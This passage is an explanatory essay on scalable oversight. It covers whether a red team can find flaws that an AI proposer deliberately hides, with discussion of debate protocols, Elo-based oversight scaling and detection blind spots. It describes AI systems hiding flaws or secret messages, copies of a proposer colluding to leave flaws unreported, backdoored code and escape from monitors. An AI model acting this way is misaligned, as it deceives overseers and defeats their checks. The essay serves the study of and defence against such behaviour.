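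Hiding is sometimes easier than detection for much more ordinary reasons. Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* considers an AI system that writes stories. The system might plagiarise, which can be easier than detecting plagiarism because the checker may have to search a huge number of texts. It might also hide a secret message in the story. Hiding the message might take polynomial time and detecting it exponential time, in which case detection would soon become impossible as messages got longer, while hiding them would stay manageable.

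The plagiarism example is difficult mostly because the checker lacks information. A checker who knows which book the system copied can confirm it in minutes. The same page discusses whether developers could train the system to produce, along with the story, a report that helps an overseer evaluate it, a problem known as informed oversight. Such a report would help the third team with honest mistakes, but a proposer would presumably leave out anything it wanted to hide.

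In other cases, finding a flaw is easier than hiding one. A liar has to keep the whole story consistent, because a critic needs only one contradiction to expose it. AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, depends on cases like this. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes debate as assuming that it is easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood.

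Which side has the advantage depends on the kind of flaw, so the employer can't accept or reject this premise outright. A memory error in a browser is fairly easy to expose because the attacker can make the program crash. Omissions from a research paper seem much harder to notice, since every AI reviewer in Litvak's test missed the same seven. If the proposer can choose what kind of flaw to leave in a plan, the employer should judge the third team by the kind it is worst at finding.

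### Flaws that nobody can point to

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build what they called an obfuscated argument, which both sides know is wrong although neither can say where the error is. This problem with debate also affects any team whose findings a judge must confirm.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can establish that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, and supports this by dividing all the smaller numbers into ranges and claiming that none contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of those claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which one. If the opponent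 picks a range anyway, the debater divides it into smaller ranges and makes the same claim about each.

The problem also turned up in debates between people about physics, where Barnes and Christiano's group found that they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. The judge sees a long argument that one side calls sound and the other says has a flaw somewhere. All the steps of an honest argument are correct, as are nearly all the steps of an obfuscated one. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

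A third team can be nearly certain that a plan has flaws without being able to name one. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a reviewer who faces this problem with code because the programmer put all the logic for a task into one giant function. Making the team as able as the proposer or letting it read all of the proposer's reasoning wouldn't solve this, because the proposer doesn't know where the flaws are either. The team's report would list no confirmed findings, and the employer might mistakenly think the team had no concerns.

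He could protect himself by refusing every plan too complicated for the team to vouch for. Barnes agrees that ignoring suspicious arguments is safe, but she worries that some honest arguments are just as long and fragile, so this policy would reject them too.

### Probabilities in place of a located flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the critic doesn't have to locate the flaw. One AI system, called Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach something simple enough for a person to judge. Alice gets an initial reward that depends on how strongly Bob agrees with her main claim. After that, she can earn more only by correctly predicting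 the direction of his errors.

Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can give each a 90% probability. Alice will most likely pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she uses the same trick at the next level, his estimate will be off by about one point. She gains very little from a flaw she can't locate. An honest Alice does better, because she can keep pursuing Bob's errors until the human judge confirms that she was right.

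Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that honesty pays under these rules, but only on certain conditions:

- Alice must be able to find a stable argument, one in which small errors in the subclaims can't change the conclusion. If two thirds of studies show that a drug works, a few bad studies won't reverse the majority. If 50 of 99 show it, a single bad study will.
- She must know the answers to the subclaims she uses.
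- Bob needs more computing power than Alice. The theoretical limit on how much more grows at least eightfold with every subclaim added to a step, so each step can have only a few.
- The person who judges the last subclaim must judge it correctly.

The proof also covers Bob's average success over many questions, so he could still fail on individual ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability slightly differently, which made its main theorem wrong.

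If Alice has no stable argument, she loses even when she is right. The employer is still safe, but he misses out on a good plan.

Barnes commented on the forum post that the technical work impressed her but shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She doesn't think the protocol solves the original examples. She acknowledges that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments of this kind.

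The protocol also doesn't help a weak critic against a strong proposer. Another commenter asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Geoffrey Irving, one of the protocol's designers, replied that the two are supposed to have similar abilities and that Bob has to know what Alice knows. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against. So the proof replaces the premise that finding a flaw is as easy as hiding one, but it still relies on the premises of equal ability and equal information.

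*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer protocol that removes some of the other conditions. Alice states which of her subclaims are true, and Bob either picks one to examine or shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors. Suppose Alice's main claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and she says that 66 do. If the main claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking one of them at random, even if he doesn't know which they are. If she says that only 50 papers support it, Bob might have to check all 50, so he can object that her argument is too sensitive and win.

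With three levels of subclaims, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of following a false claim all the way down. About 190 repetitions would catch Alice 95% of the time, while examining the entire tree would mean checking 970,299 claims. This guarantee applies to every individual question, and Bob's best strategy no longer depends on what Alice does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same problems without assumptions about how people judge.

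Both protocols treat the human judge's answers as correct. When a commenter asked what would happen if people have systematic biases, such as distrusting claims with a negative tone, Irving called this "a big issue". He also worries about such biases in AI safety research, where people want to believe that a new method works.

### How much stronger is strong enough?

Even if finding a flaw is no harder than hiding one, a red team only slightly better than the proposer will still lose often. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how the difference in ability between two language models affects who wins in four games where one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it.

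Engels and colleagues rated the models with Elo scores, which are used in chess to predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. Each model got separate ratings for attacking and overseeing, because a model can be better at one than the other. They then compared these ratings with the model's Chatbot Arena score, a rough measure of general ability based on which models' answers people prefer.

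| Game | What the overseer does | Who gained more from general ability | Estimated success when the overseer is 400 points weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a secret killer among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden malfunction in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
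| Wargames | A monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseer | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues calculated the percentages by assuming that a trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee a stronger one still. They chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of success. The 400 points are the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the final attacker. The 51.7% for Debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random.

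The third team is supposed to be the stronger side, so its position is the reverse of the one in the last column. In three of the four games, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, which is encouraging. But in Backdoor Code, the game most like reviewing a plan, more capable reviewers did hardly any better. More capable attackers did much better, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the reviewer than those written by weaker models. The programs were short and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, so these results don't establish what would happen with a large plan.

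Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that one language model's attempts to jailbreak another succeed much less often once the target is more capable than the attacker.

The Elo formula gives the overseer's chance of winning as

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

If the overseer's rating is 400 points higher, its chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^−1) = 1 ÷ 1.1, or 10 in 11, so it still loses about 1 game in 11. An 800-point lead reduces the chance of losing to 1 in 101, and a 1,200-point lead reduces it to 1 in 1,001. Each additional 400 points cuts the chance of losing by a factor of about ten.

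These leads are differences in skill at the game, and a lead in general ability may produce a much smaller lead in the game. Suppose two sides of equal general ability are evenly matched, and each extra point of general ability adds only half a point of skill at finding flaws. A third team with 400 points more general ability than the proposer would then lead by 200 points in the game and lose about one time in four.

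The risk also grows with the number of flawed plans. If a proposer hides a flaw in each of ten plans and the team has a 1 in 11 chance of missing each one, there is a 61% chance that at least one gets through. Engels and colleagues suggest expressing this kind of risk as a half-life, the time until the chance that oversight has failed at least once reaches 50%. At a miss rate of 1 in 11, the half-life is about seven hidden flaws.

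### Blind spots that more attempts don't remove

If some flaws are invisible to everyone on the red team, a larger Elo lead can't make the team's chance of losing arbitrarily small, even though the Elo formula implies that it can.

Suppose each attempt has an independent 50% chance of finding a flaw. The chance that five attempts all miss it is 0.5^5, or about 3.1%. If this holds for only 80% of flaws and the team can't see the other 20% at all, five attempts miss 20% + 80% × 3.1%, or about 22.5% of flaws.

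| Attempts | Flaws missed if the team can see every kind | Flaws missed if 20% are invisible to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.1% |

Going from five attempts to ten doubles the cost and improves the second result by less than three percentage points. If the employer measures the team's detection rate only with flaws the team can see, he will calculate the 3.1% and never learn about the 20% it can't see. The AI code reviewers tested with *CyberDual* tended to miss the same flaws, which suggests that such blind spots are common.

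This also limits how much a clean report can reassure him about a single plan. Suppose he starts out thinking the plan has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If a team that misses 3.1% of flaws finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.35%. If the team misses 22.5%, the chance falls only to 2.4%, and even unlimited attempts by that team wouldn't bring it below 2.2%.

Missing 22.5% of flaws may be acceptable when the flaws are honest mistakes, because the employer can correct for the missed ones by dividing the number found by the detection rate. The correction fails if the proposer knows what the team can't see and hides its flaw there, because the team's detection rate for that flaw is then zero and the chance stays at 10%.

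The obvious way to lower the floor is to add a different kind of team. Another copy of the first team would leave it at 20%, but a team that can find half of the flaws the first can't would lower it to 10%, given enough attempts by both.

### When the proposer is the strongest system available

If the proposer is the most capable AI system in the world, there is no more capable system to attack its plans. The red team then has to rely on other advantages, such as more time, more copies, better tools, human help and access to the proposer's reasoning.

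Time is the easiest advantage to give a red team. If the proposer spends an hour on a plan, a weaker team can spend a month on it, or many copies of a weaker system can work on it in parallel. A team that has a 20% chance of finding a flaw in each independent attempt needs 14 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it. People may be less able than the proposer overall but still notice different things, and they may know facts about the employer's business that no AI system has seen.

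Irving, like Christiano, sees access to the proposer's reasoning as a defence against deceit. He thinks the proposer shouldn't be able to hide things from the critic if the two are similar models and the critic can attend to the proposer's thoughts or to everything in its context. The natural way to get a similar model is to copy the proposer. A copy would be exactly as capable and could understand the proposer's reasoning better than any other reviewer could.

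A copy of the proposer is the reviewer best placed to find a deliberate flaw, but it also has the strongest reason not to report it. If the proposer hid a flaw because it wanted the plan to go into effect, its copy probably wants the same thing. The copy can recognise what the proposer was doing, because it would have done the same, and leave the flaw out of its report without the two ever communicating. Engels and colleagues mention a similar weakness in debate, where two advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge instead of arguing against each other.

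The employer can test for this by planting flaws. Suppose he mixes 50 plans with known flaws into the copy's work, and it reports 45 of them but finds nothing in the proposer's plans. If the copy is honest, that is excellent evidence that the proposer's plans are sound, but a dishonest copy could produce the same result if it can tell which flaws the employer planted.

He can make that harder by having another copy of the proposer write the flawed plans, so that the planted flaws look like ones the proposer would hide. He can also have a different system rewrite every plan before the reviewing copy sees it, which would remove some hidden signals but might also remove the flaw. If the reviewing copy can't tell a planted flaw from a real one, it has to report both or risk exposure. None of this works if the copies that write the flawed plans deliberately hide the flaws badly.

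A record of the team's attempts also helps, because it shows what the team tried and why each attempt failed. But a capable copy could write a convincing record of a search it never seriously made, so somebody would have to repeat some of the attempts. A copy is probably safest as an additional reviewer. Any flaw it reports is worth checking, whatever its motives, but if it reports none, that should count for little unless a team the employer trusts has also looked.

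### Why the third team doesn't write the plans

If the employer trusts a team that is stronger than the proposer, he could have that team write the plans instead. He might choose not to for several reasons.

The red team may be too slow to write the plans itself. If it takes a month to write a plan and a week to attack one, writing the 1,000 plans the employer needs would take more than 83 years. He needs attacks on only a random sample of them, and attacking 200 would take less than four years.

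The third team may also be better at attacking plans than at writing them. An engineer who can find the weak point in a bridge can't necessarily design a better one. Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings, so a team can be rated higher at finding flaws than the proposer is at hiding them and still be a worse designer.

Some of the team's advantages also exist only after the proposer has finished. A team of people and weaker AI systems can run the finished program and read the proposer's notes, and it may find serious flaws in a design it could not have invented.

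If the team wrote the plans itself, somebody else would have to attack them too. The employer may trust the team's motives, but the team can still make mistakes, and it is likely to overlook them when it checks its own work.

None of these reasons applies if the employer needs a single plan, has time to wait for it, and has a trusted team that could write it equally well. In that case he should ask the team. This is awkward for the bounding argument, which is strongest when the team is better than the proposer at everything, because the proposer is then least necessary. The argument is most useful when the proposer is much better at inventing plans and the team is at least as good at finding their flaws. That combination seems plausible for software, where the team can run tests, and less so for a long-term policy.

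### What a conditional bound would have to state

The premises are too uncertain for the employer to claim simply that the risk is below some number. He can claim that it is below some number if certain conditions hold, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues do for their protocol. He would have to state:

- who was on the third team, how much time and computing power it had, and what tools and information it could use, much as the design basis threat specifies the mock attackers at a nuclear plant;
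- how it chose which plans to attack, and whether the proposer could have learned from its earlier findings;
- what share of deliberately hidden flaws it found in tests, who hid them, and which kinds of flaw nobody tested;
- why he thinks the team reported everything it saw;
- what the judge did with suspicions that the team couldn't pin down;
- which version of the proposer the claim covers, since a more capable version could hide flaws that this one can't.

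Suppose the team attacks 200 of the 800 passed plans, chosen at random, and finds nothing. This implies that at most about 1.5% of passed plans have flaws the team can find. In a separate test, the team finds 40 of 50 flaws that a copy of the proposer tried its best to hide. That result is compatible with a detection rate as low as 66%. To account for flaws the team would miss, the employer divides 1.5% by 0.66 and gets a limit of about 2.2%, or 18 of the 800 plans. Allowing for chance error in both estimates, he can be at least 92.5% confident in this limit, provided that the flaws in the test were as hard to find as any the proposer would really hide.

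The limit of 18 plans may be good enough if a flaw would only waste money, but it is nearly useless if one flaw could cause a catastrophe. If the proposer hid a single catastrophic flaw in one of the 800 plans, the team would have a one-in-four chance of attacking that plan and, if it did, an 80% chance of finding the flaw. The plan would therefore go into effect four times out of five. To do better, the employer would have to send the team every plan that could cause a catastrophe. Even then, he could claim only that the team would have found a flaw hidden in one of them about 80% of the time, provided the flaw was of a tested kind.
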